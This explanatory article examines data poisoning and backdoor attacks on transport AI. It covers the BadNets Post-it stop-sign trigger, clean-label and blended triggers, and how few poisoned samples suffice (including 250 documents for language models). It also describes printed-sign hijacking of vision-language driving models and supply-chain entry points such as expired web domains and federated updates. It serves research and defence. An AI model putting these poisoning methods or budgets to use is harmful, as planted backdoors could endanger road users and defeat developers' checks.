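# Poisoned training data in transport AI, and why opaque models hide it

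## What transport systems learn from data, and how that learning can be attacked

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Researchers study it as part of adversarial machine learning, the branch of computer security that deals with attacks on models that learn from examples. It matters to transport because vehicles and traffic-control systems now rely on such models for safety-relevant judgements, such as whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian, which speed limit applies, and how long the queue at the next junction will be. Engineers can review a hand-written rule line by line, but they cannot tell why a large trained model makes its decisions by reading the millions of numbers it consists of. Researchers call this low explainability, or opacity.

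### How a sign-reading camera gets its behaviour

To train a windscreen camera to recognise road signs, a developer might collect 50,000 photographs and have people label each with the correct name, such as "stop", "give way" or "30 km/h limit". The computer represents each photograph $x_i$ as a grid of brightness values and its label $y_i$ as one entry from a fixed list. These pairs make up the training set $D$.

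The model is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an image into a score for every sign on the list. The symbol $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers, the weights. They start out random, and so do the answers. Training then looks for weights that make this average small:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ is large when the model gives a low score to the label in the training set, and small when it gives a high one. The algorithm takes the photographs in batches, calculates which way to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves it a little, repeating this over many passes through the data. No one specifies which features to use, so the weights come to respond to any feature that helps lower the average loss, whether it is the octagonal shape of a stop sign or one photographer's watermark.

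Poisoning works because every training example contributes a term to that sum, and the algorithm cannot check whether a label is true. Anyone who controls some of the terms can therefore influence the final weights.

The developer also keeps some labelled photographs out of training. During validation, the developer tries the model on these photographs to choose between versions and decide when to stop training. A final test on other unseen photographs gives the main accuracy figure, which is the clean accuracy as long as none of the photographs contains an attacker's signal. At deployment, copies of the model go into cars, usually with fixed weights, and classify unlabelled signs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), builds on the same split between training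 and deployment.

Reading signs is a small part of what vehicles learn to do. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a pipeline that starts with cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Software cleans and combines the readings. Learned models and some hand-written rules then detect, classify and track objects and predict what they will do, and the results go to planning and control. The survey also lists neural networks that flag anomalies, which are readings that do not fit the usual pattern.

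Engineers have begun to use learned models for planning. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) discusses research systems such as DriveLM, which asks a vision-language model (one that takes in images and text and answers in text) a chain of questions about the road scene before it issues driving commands. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Wang, Wang and Ban) covers systems outside the vehicle, including deep-learning models that forecast traffic across a road network and signal controllers that rely on vehicle trajectories from cameras. In these systems, a wrong queue estimate leads to bad signal timing and delay, and a wrong travel time can send drivers onto a road that is already full. All of these research surveys and papers establish which functions engineers build as learned models, but they give much less evidence of how many vehicles in service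 run them.

### Data poisoning and its three aims

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. In Gupta and Passerone's formal version, the attacker turns the training set $D$ into $D'=D\cup\Delta$, where $\Delta$ holds the injected, altered or mislabelled examples and a budget $\epsilon$ limits their number. The attacker picks $\Delta$ to make the trained model as wrong as possible, either in general or on chosen inputs, while keeping $D'$ close enough to $D$ to pass the developer's data checks.

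The union sign is slightly too narrow, since taken literally it only lets the attacker add things, and the same survey counts deletion and alteration as poisoning too. Writing $R$ for the examples that the attacker removes or overwrites repairs it:

$$D'=(D\setminus R)\cup\Delta$$

The poisoning rate is then $|\Delta|/|D'|$, the share of the training examples that the attacker controls. A hundred doctored photographs among 50,000 make a rate of 0.2%. (An attacker who only deletes has a poisoning rate of zero by this measure, so deletions need a count of their own.)

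Attackers can have different aims for those hundred photographs. The crudest is to lower the model's accuracy across the board, which NIST's taxonomy classes as an "availability" attack because it makes the model useless to everyone. An attacker might swap sign labels in bulk until the camera confuses signs of every kind. Vassilev and colleagues note that simple label-swapping may require poisoning a large percentage of the training examples, and that developers can usually detect the result from their standard performance figures. A camera that fails validation should never reach a car, so the likely damage is cost and delay.

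Targeted poisoning aims to make a model err on one chosen input or a handful, such as the speed-limit sign outside a particular school as seen from the approaching lane. The attacker does not need to do anything more once the model is in the car. Targeted poisoning is easy for an attacker who can write false labels, so most research on it studies clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example still has a label that looks correct. Some attacks target a whole subgroup of inputs, such as every sign photographed in snow.

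A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be an object, a pattern, a manoeuvre or a condition. Gu and colleagues published the first backdoor attack by data poisoning in 2017, using a small patch added to training images. A backdoored sign reader still classifies a plain stop sign as "stop" but misclassifies the same sign when it has a certain sticker on it. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Both can be high at once because they are measured on separate sets of inputs.

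Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the input at deployment. This makes them harder to carry out, because someone has to put the trigger, such as a sticker, on a sign that the car will pass. But the attacker can choose when and where the failure happens, and a trigger that rarely occurs in ordinary traffic gives nobody reason to be suspicious beforehand.

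The terms for these attacks overlap. NIST's index uses "data poisoning" both for the whole family and for one type of availability attack. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, find the taxonomy repetitive and group five of its identifiers under data poisoning. NIST also lists model poisoning separately, in which the attacker alters the weights directly and may plant the same kind of backdoor without changing any training data. A backdoor in a model therefore does not prove that anyone tampered with its data.

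Any result in this field also depends on its threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can access. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about these but may be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. Grey-box attackers fall somewhere between. White-box assumptions are very strong, as Vassilev and colleagues say, and are mainly useful for testing a system against the worst case. A backdoor is much less worrying if only an insider with the full training set could plant it than if a stranger could do so by uploading photographs.

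### Attacks that leave the training alone

An evasion attack alters the input of an already trained model. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which Hsiao and colleagues used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier read it as 80. This could look like a backdoor attack, which can also involve altering a sign, but a model learns a backdoor during training. A rough test is to replace the model with one trained on clean data and keep the scene the same. A backdoor's error should disappear, because the new model never learnt the association, whereas the mirror may still work. The test is rough because some evasion attacks exploit quirks of a single model that a replacement would not share. Many do work on other models, though, so attackers can develop them on a substitute model of their own.

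Sensor spoofing feeds a false physical signal to the sensors. If a transmitter imitates a positioning satellite, the navigation software may work correctly and still place the vehicle in the wrong street. Wang and colleagues use "data poisoning" for attacks at the moment of decision as well as attacks on training, with what they call "a little abuse of the terminology". They report that such attacks have already happened in practice, but their examples are false satellite signals, replayed lidar data and lights shone into cameras, none of which alters training data. Their examples of poisoning in the strict sense come from research, such as a study in which Jiang and colleagues put adversarial traffic signs into the training data of a vehicle's vision system.

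Ordinary software compromise bypasses the model. An intruder who gets into a car's internal network can send false braking messages without fooling a classifier. NIST's taxonomy excludes attacks on the surrounding platform, which fall under conventional cybersecurity. A single attack can still involve both software compromise and data poisoning, as when someone breaks into a labelling server and relabels a hundred stop signs. This counts as poisoning because the attacker changed the training data, regardless of how they got in.

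Vision-language models give attackers another route because they can take text in a scene as an instruction. Burbano and colleagues hijacked such models with printed signs, without knowing the models' weights or training data. The attacks succeeded in 81.8% of attempts on DriveLM and, at best, in more than 87% on a real robotic vehicle.

### Three borderline cases

Suppose a labelling contractor's software crashes and loses the labels for every cyclist in one week of recordings. Training then treats those cyclists as background, and the finished detector misses some cyclists. This is not data poisoning, because nobody did it on purpose. Vassilev and colleagues likewise exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary. If an employee had deleted the same labels out of malice, it would be poisoning, even though the two training sets would be identical. The definition therefore depends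 on intent, which no analysis of the data can establish.

Intent makes no difference to the cyclist, but it belongs in the definition because a competent adversary will choose errors that validation is likely to miss. Errors caused by a crash aren't chosen this way, so a check that catches most accidental errors may catch few attacks.

An attack is harder to classify when the model retrains on its own records. Suppose someone transmits false satellite positions near a bus depot and the buses log them. This begins as spoofing, but it becomes poisoning if the operator retrains an anomaly detector on those logs a month later and the detector learns to treat the false positions as normal. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same mechanism in industrial plants, where operators often retrain attack detectors on operating data because the plant's signals drift over time. An attacker who imitates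 a corrupted sensor's signals during that period can cause the detector to miss the real attack later. Retraining on operational data is not unusual, and Kiribuchi and colleagues include it in their general picture of an AI system.

One transmission can therefore be two attacks, one on the buses that receive it and one on the detector later trained on the logs. It is best counted as poisoning only when the attacker meant the logs to reach the training set. If they only wanted to confuse the buses that afternoon, the later damage to the detector is an accident and belongs with the lost labels, however hostile the attacker was. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over training. The real-world incidents they list involve Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service. None of these is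 a transport system, but all three kept learning from material that outsiders sent in, which gave attackers a route into the training data.

In the last case, the model learns a trigger that nobody planted. Suppose most of the training photographs of 30 km/h signs come from one town, where the poles have a green band, and the model learns to associate green bands with "30". If a 50 sign has a green band under it, the camera may then report 30. This looks like a backdoor, because the model is accurate on ordinary signs and makes one specific error when one specific object is present. But it is a spurious correlation, since nobody put it there deliberately. A vandal who noticed it and painted green bands on other poles would be carrying out an evasion attack.

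How ordinary the object looks does not show whether the behaviour was planted, since Wenger and colleagues deliberately poisoned face-recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Khaddaj and colleagues showed that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features in the data without additional assumptions about the attack. An engineer who discovers the green-band behaviour may therefore be unable to tell, from the data and the model alone, whether it is an accident that more photographs could correct or an attack that should be reported to the police.

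### The argument in four premises

People who consider poisoned training data a danger to transport argue that an attacker could injure people by changing what a model learns, long before the vehicle sets off. Their argument rests on four premises, which must all hold for the same attacker and the same system. For example, an experiment that succeeds with a tenth of the training set poisoned gives the argument little support if the people with a motive can reach only a thousandth of it.

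1. **Access.** Someone who wants to cause harm can alter the data from which a transport model learns, somewhere between the sensor and the training run.
2. **Sufficiency of a little poison.** The small share of the data that such a person can realistically alter is enough to plant behaviour that works reliably outside the laboratory.
3. **Failure of checks.** The poisoned model passes its tests, and people who inspect the data, the weights or the model's explanations do not find what the attacker planted.
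4. **Physical harm.** The trigger reaches a system in operation, the wrong output gets past the other sensors, the monitors and any human in charge, and the vehicle or signal then does something that endangers people.

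## How poisoned road-sign images plant a hidden trigger

The best-known backdoor in a road-sign reader uses a yellow sticky note on a stop sign as its trigger. It comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which started this line of research. The networks in that paper are small by today's standards, but *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) still followed its method almost step for step.

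Gu and colleagues imagine a customer who hands a network's training over to an outside company. The customer chooses the network's design and accepts the trained model only if it scores well enough on labelled photographs the customer has kept private. Within those limits, a dishonest trainer can do anything, including setting weights by hand. The trainer therefore has far more power than an outsider uploading photographs, but Gu and colleagues used little of it in their main experiment. They added doctored photographs with false labels to the training set and trained the network more or less as usual.

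### Two tasks in one sum

Honest training minimises the average loss $L(\theta)$ over $n$ labelled photographs. Suppose the attacker takes $m$ photographs of stop signs, pastes the trigger onto each (the function $T$), and labels them all $t$, which here means "speed limit". The training algorithm then receives $n+m$ examples and minimises

$$L_{\text{pois}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n+m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x_j)),t\big)\right]$$

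Writing $p=m/(n+m)$ for the poisoning rate and $L_{\text{trig}}$ for the average loss on the doctored copies, this becomes

$$L_{\text{pois}}(\theta)=(1-p)\,L(\theta)+p\,L_{\text{trig}}(\theta)$$

The attacker has in effect added a second task, and $p$ sets how much it counts.

Both terms can be small at once because they concern different images. If the same plain stop sign were labelled "stop" in one sum and "speed limit" in the other, no weights could make both terms small. Khan and Abusaqer's experiments show the difference a trigger makes. When they gave random wrong labels to 20% of a set of handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier lost 7 points of accuracy. When they also stamped a small white square on the relabelled images and gave them all the same label, the classifier lost a quarter of a point and gave the attacker's label to 98.8% of triggered images.

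A toy sign reader makes the reason plain. Let it answer "stop" whenever this score is positive, and "speed limit" otherwise:

$$s(x,z)=w\cdot x+v\,z$$

Here $x$ holds the ordinary features of the sign, such as its shape and colour, and $z$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. On every clean photograph $z=0$, so the weight $v$ has no effect on the model's accuracy there, and validation on clean photographs can't reveal its value. Only the outputs for the doctored copies depend on $v$. Training lowers $v$ until it is negative enough to outweigh $w\cdot x$, and the model then classifies a stop sign with the trigger as a speed limit.

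*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves a general version of this, which it describes as "learning two classifiers in one". It defines a model family's memorisation capacity as, roughly, the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that the family can label arbitrarily while still classifying all the normal data correctly. A family with no memorisation capacity cannot learn a backdoor of this kind, and the paper gives some natural problems where this holds. A network with millions of weights, trained on a few thousand sign photographs, probably does have capacity to spare.

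Real photographs differ from the toy example because yellow patches also appear in clean images and both tasks have to share weights. Some interference is therefore likely, and it occurred in the sign experiment.

### The stop-sign experiment

Gu and colleagues used a public set of 8,612 photographs of US road signs, which they sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Their network was Faster R-CNN, a standard detector at the time, which finds regions of a picture that may contain a sign and then classifies them. They tried three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. They added the triggers digitally and scaled them to the sign, but could not match the camera's viewing angle. They give no poisoning rate for the signs.

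The unpoisoned model correctly classified 90.0% of clean signs, and the model poisoned with a yellow-square trigger correctly classified 89.3%, a gap few customers would question. The poisoned model also classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square on them as speed-limit signs.

| Model | All clean signs | Clean stop signs | Clean speed-limit signs | Clean warning signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
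|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 89.7% | 88.3% | 91.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 87.8% | 82.9% | 93.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 88.4% | 76.3% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 89.9% | 84.7% | 93.1% | 93.7% |

The average understates the damage to speed-limit signs. With the bomb trigger, clean accuracy on these signs fell by 12 points, from 88.3% to 76.3%, while the average fell by less than 3. The published figures are consistent with an average that weights speed-limit signs at about 22%, stop signs at 30% and warning signs at 47%. The yellow-square model lost 5.4 points on speed-limit signs, but gains on warning signs offset much of that loss. All three triggers reduced accuracy on the class that received the false labels, perhaps because the network had to learn two very different kinds of picture as one class.

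These backdoors pass validation if the customer checks only overall accuracy. Someone who compared the bomb model's accuracy on each class with a clean model's would have had good reason to question it. But a customer who outsourced the training probably doesn't have a clean model.

A sticker might confuse any sign-recognition model, even one trained on clean data. Gu and colleagues compared a clean model with a backdoored one, using a variant of the attack in which the yellow square makes the backdoored model assign any sign to a randomly chosen wrong class. When the signs carried the square, the clean model's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, and the backdoored model's fell from 86.4% to 1.3%. This suggests that the poisoned training, rather than the sticker alone, caused nearly all of the backdoored model's errors on these signs.

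Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored model labelled the stop sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a trigger learnt from digitally edited images can work on a real object, but the test used only one photograph of one sign, with no moving camera and no vehicle acting on the result.

### What survived retraining on Swedish signs

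Developers often take a model that someone else has trained and adapt it to their own task, which is called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US sign reader and retrained it on clean photographs of Swedish signs in five classes. Following common practice, they kept the convolutional layers, which detect shapes and colours, and trained new final layers to turn those features into sign names.

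The resulting backdoored model correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A model adapted from the unpoisoned US network scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the backdoored model and 2.5 points in the unpoisoned one, but the backdoored model did slightly better on clean signs.

The network's internal activity suggests why. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that activated only when the trigger was in the picture, and the same neurons responded to triggered Swedish signs. Retraining did not change this layer. Because clean Swedish photographs do not activate these neurons, the new final layers had little opportunity to learn to ignore them.

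The backdoor that survived was weaker than the original. The model did not reliably mistake one kind of sign for another, and it still read most triggered signs correctly. To strengthen the effect, Gu and colleagues amplified the trigger neurons by a factor $k$. At $k=10$, accuracy fell to 49.7% on triggered signs and 71.3% on clean ones; at $k=20$, to 45.1% and 68.3%; and at $k=100$, to 30.8% and 59.4%. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract seems to be the gap between the unpoisoned model and the $k=20$ model on triggered signs. The $k=20$ model is also 4.4 points less accurate than the unpoisoned one on clean signs. Amplification requires changing the weights directly, so an attacker who can only alter photographs cannot do it.

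### Correct labels and faint triggers

The BadNets method leaves evidence in the training set, namely photographs of stop signs labelled "speed limit". In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) hid 100 images mislabelled in this way among 50,000 everyday pictures, then scored every image with a classifier trained on 1,024 trustworthy ones. The 300 images that fitted their labels worst included about 20 of the poisoned ones, more than enough to alert anyone inspecting them.

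Clean-label poisoning removes that evidence because every poisoned image keeps its correct label. An attacker who wants the trigger to mean "speed limit" adds it to images of genuine speed-limit signs. The naive version of this attack barely works. When Turner and colleagues tried it, the success rate passed 50% for only one class, even at 25% poisoning.

The reason is that, with the usual loss functions, an example changes the weights a lot when the model gets it wrong and very little when the model is already right. The network soon recognises a correctly labelled speed-limit sign from its shape and digits, so the photograph stops changing the weights much before the sticker has gained much influence. When the label is false, the sticker is the only feature that can account for it. Turner and colleagues therefore altered the poisoned images slightly, so that people still agreed with the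 labels but the images were hard for a model to classify from their ordinary features. The model then relied more on the trigger.

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, tried clean-label poisoning on German road signs. They had about 16,000 training photographs in 16 classes and added a faint wave pattern to 20% of one class, or about 200 images. Accuracy on clean images stayed above 95% in every class. When the target was a "50" speed-limit sign, the network often gave that label to other signs carrying the pattern, most easily to other speed-limit signs. But the pattern often had to be stronger at deployment than in training, and the more extensive success figures average only the seven classes easiest to attack. The pattern also covers the whole image, so it is much harder to reproduce on a street than a sticker.

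Barni and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more poisoned data than one that uses false labels. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate and still succeed less often, but *Narcissus* (2022) reports success with 0.05% of the training set poisoned.

Blended poisoning hides the trigger itself. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a trigger pattern $k$ into an ordinary image $x$:

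$$x'=\alpha k+(1-\alpha)x$$

A small $\alpha$ makes the pattern hard to see in the training data. The attacker can use a larger $\alpha$ at deployment, because nobody is inspecting a dataset then. Chen and colleagues blended faint sunglasses into face photographs used for training, and people wearing the same sunglasses at full strength then passed as the target person. Those photographs had false labels, so blended poisoning differs from clean-label poisoning, although an attacker can combine the two.

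It is natural to suppose that a bolder trigger in training always makes a stronger backdoor. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, show that this is false when the trigger at deployment has a fixed strength, as when a sticker on a stop sign can only be so big. In a simplified model with squared loss, the trained model's response to the trigger depends on the training strength $s$ as

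$$h(s)=\frac{a\,s}{b+c\,s^2}$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive constants set by the data and the poisoning rate. The response peaks at $s=\sqrt{b/c}$ and then declines. The explanation resembles the one for naive clean-label poisoning, in that a very bold trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy that they stop moving the weights. Clean accuracy rises with $s$ for the same reason. Flynn and colleagues saw both effects in an ordinary image network with 5% of its training data poisoned.

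### How much poison is enough?

Researchers who poison driving models usually report the share of training images they poisoned. In *CIS-BA* (2025), attack success against an object detector levelled off once poisoned images exceeded 0.9% of the training set. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports success rates of 64% and 68% on two lane detectors with 1% of the images poisoned, or 177 images. Poisoning ten times as many raised those rates only to 74% and 77%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by one to three points.

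Attacks on other systems needed a larger share of poisoned training data. In *BadDreamer* (2026), attacks on a model that predicts future video frames for a self-driving car became clearly more successful as the poisoning rate rose from 2.5% to 5%. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found that image triggers which did poorly at 1% on a general vision-language model worked consistently at about 5%. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) used rates from 10% to 40% on learned driving policies. Triggers involving more vehicles needed a higher rate, and normal driving got worse as the rate rose.

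If the same shares are needed in larger datasets, an outsider would find the attack difficult, since poisoning one per cent of ten million training images means poisoning 100,000. But experiments that vary the share of poisoned images in a dataset of fixed size also vary their number, so they cannot show which of the two matters.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Larger models got proportionally more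 text, as is normal, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share of it.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned finished models, that is, trained them further on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 during fine-tuning made little difference to the attack's success.

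This is less strange than it sounds. Clean text does not contain the trigger phrase, so it rarely contradicts the planted rule, and adding more of it mostly puts longer gaps between the poisoned documents. Manoj and Blum had already proved something similar for a family of simple models. In their theorem, a backdoor succeeds if the number of poisoned examples $m$ satisfies

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{C}{\varepsilon}\left(d+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

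Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attempt fails, $d$ measures how complex the model family is, and $C$ is a constant. The number of clean examples does not appear in the formula. The theorem only partly matches the findings of Souly and colleagues, because $m$ grows with $d$ in the theorem, while in the experiments larger models needed no more poison than small ones. However, the theorem gives an amount of poison that is sufficient, and less may be enough.

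Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, looked for an explanation in a model simple enough to solve exactly. As the poisoning rate $p$ shrinks, the trigger strength required in both training and deployment grows as $p^{-1/2}$ for a model that cannot learn new features, and as $p^{-1/4}$ for one that can, as modern networks do. Cutting the rate a hundredfold therefore requires a trigger about three times as strong for a model that learns features, compared with ten times for one that doesn't. They confirmed this difference on small image datasets. They call their finding consistent with the language-model result, but their formula doesn't reproduce that result, since 20 times as much clean data would still require a trigger about twice as strong.

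The number of poisoned examples needed can also be higher than 250. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to plant hidden actions in a 4-billion-parameter language model that uses software tools. Again, the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, decided whether the backdoor worked. But nothing worked below 750, even when those 750 were 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The share still mattered for concealment, because the backdoor tended to stay hidden only when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones.

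### Would a few hundred images poison a driving model?

The argument about clean data applies to pictures as well as text. Ordinary street scenes do not teach a network that a particular sticker is harmless if that sticker never appears in them. Chen and colleagues' face experiment also suggests this, since 57 poisoned images in a collection of around 600,000, or about 0.01%, gave an attack success rate of over 90%. However, all 57 were labelled with one person's name, and the average person in the collection had fewer than 500 photographs, so the poisoned images were probably a tenth or more of those under that name. The label "stop sign" covers far more images than any one person's name, so 57 poisoned images would be a smaller share of it.

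Souly and colleagues' result may not transfer directly to road signs, because they used the same string of characters as the trigger every time, whereas a sticker on a sign looks different depending on distance, angle, light and dirt. The network has to learn to treat all of those appearances as the same trigger, which may well take more examples. The behaviour they planted, producing gibberish, is also an easy one. They say they do not know whether more complex behaviour needs more poison, but more elaborate triggers needed higher poisoning rates in the driving-policy experiments, which suggests that it can.

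Later training on clean data may help the defender too. It gradually weakened another language-model backdoor, one that made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the further training that a commercial model goes through. Image networks, unlike language models, usually pass over their training set many times (Barni and colleagues' sign reader made 100 passes), which helps the attacker because each poisoned photograph can change the weights many times.

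A direct test would keep the same 177 poisoned lane images and add clean driving footage until the training set was 20 times as large, lowering the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.05%. The rate sweeps on driving models described above do not do this. If attack success stayed near 64%, a few hundred photographs from a single contributor could poison a very large dataset. If it fell sharply, the attacker would need to control a sizeable part of the data supply.

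## Who can tamper with training data, and what records of its origin can prove

A few hundred poisoned photographs are dangerous only if someone can get them into a training set. Many people handle a picture of a stop sign before it is used to train a car's model, and several of them may work outside the company that builds the car. The table lists the steps in rough order, though few projects would include all of them.

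| Step | Who could tamper | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Recording on the road | Anyone who can arrange what the camera sees | A good guess at where recording cars drive |
| Labelling | An employee of the labelling contractor | An ordinary work account |
| Adding public data | Whoever controls a file or web page in the dataset | Sometimes only a small payment |
| Starting from a downloaded model | The model's publisher, or someone who swaps the file | A model that developers want to download |
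| Training by another company | That company's staff, or the authors of software it uses | Access to the training run |
| Adding simulated or generated scenes | Whoever supplies the simulator's objects or the image generator | A place among the simulator's suppliers |
| Learning from cars in service | An owner of a participating car, or an intruder in it | Control of one or more cars |

### Staged scenes and false labels

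An attacker can try to poison training data without access to a computer, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign along a route that recording cars use. Altering the scene is easy. Gupta and Passerone describe many experiments in which researchers fooled finished models with altered signs, posters on the road surface and fake pedestrians on electronic displays. The researchers weren't trying to get these images into a training set, though, and a developer may train on only a fraction of what its cars record.

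The attacker's bigger problem is that an honest labeller will label a stickered stop sign "stop", which is correct and teaches the model nothing false. To teach the model that the sticker means "speed limit", the attacker would have to put stickers on real speed-limit signs. Turner and colleagues found that this kind of clean-label poisoning barely worked until they also altered the images digitally, which someone at the roadside can't easily do.

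Models that learn from behaviour look more exposed to tampering. A model that predicts where the car in front will go learns from what cars in the recordings did next, so nobody labels anything by hand. Two drivers who stage an odd manoeuvre in front of a recording car supply both the trigger and the "correct" answer.

Labellers have better access than anyone on the street, because changing labels is their job. They can leave the pictures unaltered and use a feature that some already contain, such as a green band on a pole, as the trigger. The most direct evidence of real sabotage also comes from labelling. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had circumvented their systems. One respondent wrote that a partner's labelling staff "feel threatened by automation, and either stall or sabotage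 the labeling effort", which harmed the models. The survey was anonymous and does not give that respondent's industry. Slow work and bad labels make a model worse in general, and nothing in the reply suggests a backdoor, though a more patient person with the same access could have tried to plant one.

### Public data and downloaded models

Many large public image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the pictures would take up too much space or raise copyright problems. Each user of such a list has to download the pictures, and by then some of the websites' domains have expired and are for sale. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned pictures.

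The buyer of a lapsed site can't change the captions, but Carlini and colleagues found that this hardly matters. They replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in their own copy of the list and trained a model on it to match images with text. In 60% of cases, the attack made the model misclassify a picture they had chosen. They also bought some of the lapsed sites and left them empty to see who requested pictures from them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads of the collections they were studying, and they could have poisoned every download.

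Publishers of driving datasets usually distribute the actual recordings, so this route doesn't apply to them directly. It may still reach vehicles indirectly, because vision-language models, like the one in the research system DriveLM, typically learn from huge collections of web images before training on road scenes.

In a second survey, of 271 practitioners, 48.1% said they fine-tuned third-party models and only 24.3% said they used none (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*). An attacker who poisons such a model doesn't need access to the developer's own data. The backdoor that Gu and colleagues carried over to Swedish signs was much weaker after retraining, but according to NIST's attack taxonomy (2025), other researchers have since designed backdoors specifically to survive retraining of a network's last layers.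 Such an attack is more plausible from an insider at a popular publisher, who can reach everyone who downloads the next version, than from a stranger, who has to persuade developers to choose an unknown model.

### Training elsewhere, and training on invented scenes

A company that trains a model for a customer can change the weights however it likes, as Gu and colleagues assumed. It can also attack the model without altering the data or editing the final weights. NIST describes backdoors built into the structure of the network, and an attack that manipulates the random choices made during training to lower accuracy on selected classes. People who write shared software have some of the same power. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 88.8% of practitioners built their models partly with open-source code. The paper also cites attacks in which a tampered software library changes only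 the order of the training examples or the starting weights, which would leave every photograph in the training set genuine and correctly labelled.

A training company that did this deliberately would be risking its business, so a disgruntled employee or an intruder seems the likelier culprit.

Simulated scenes give an attacker an unusual advantage because the simulator generates the labels automatically. If someone tampers with the stock model of a cyclist so that one version is labelled "background", every scene containing that version will have the same wrong label, and no human labeller will be there to notice. Scenes produced by a generative model add another risk, because someone may have poisoned that model's own training data in any of the ways above. These concerns are based on how the tools work, not on any known incident.

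### Learning from cars in service

Customers' cars can help train the next model. In the simplest arrangement, they send recordings back to the manufacturer. This raises the problem of staged scenes again, because an attacker could stage one in front of any participating car.

Federated learning keeps the recordings in the cars. A central server sends the current weights $\theta_t$ to $K$ cars, each car trains them a little further on its own recordings, and it returns only the resulting change in the weights, $\Delta_k$. In the simplest version the server averages the changes and adds them to the model:

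$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

Then the next round begins.

If one car out of 1,000 drives past a staged scene, it computes its update correctly from bad data, and the server divides the effect by 1,000. This is a weak form of data poisoning. An intruder who controls the car's software can send back any numbers, including an update inflated to cancel the division. This is model poisoning, because the intruder doesn't need to alter the recordings. The server can cap the size of each update, but NIST considers this a partial remedy that usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

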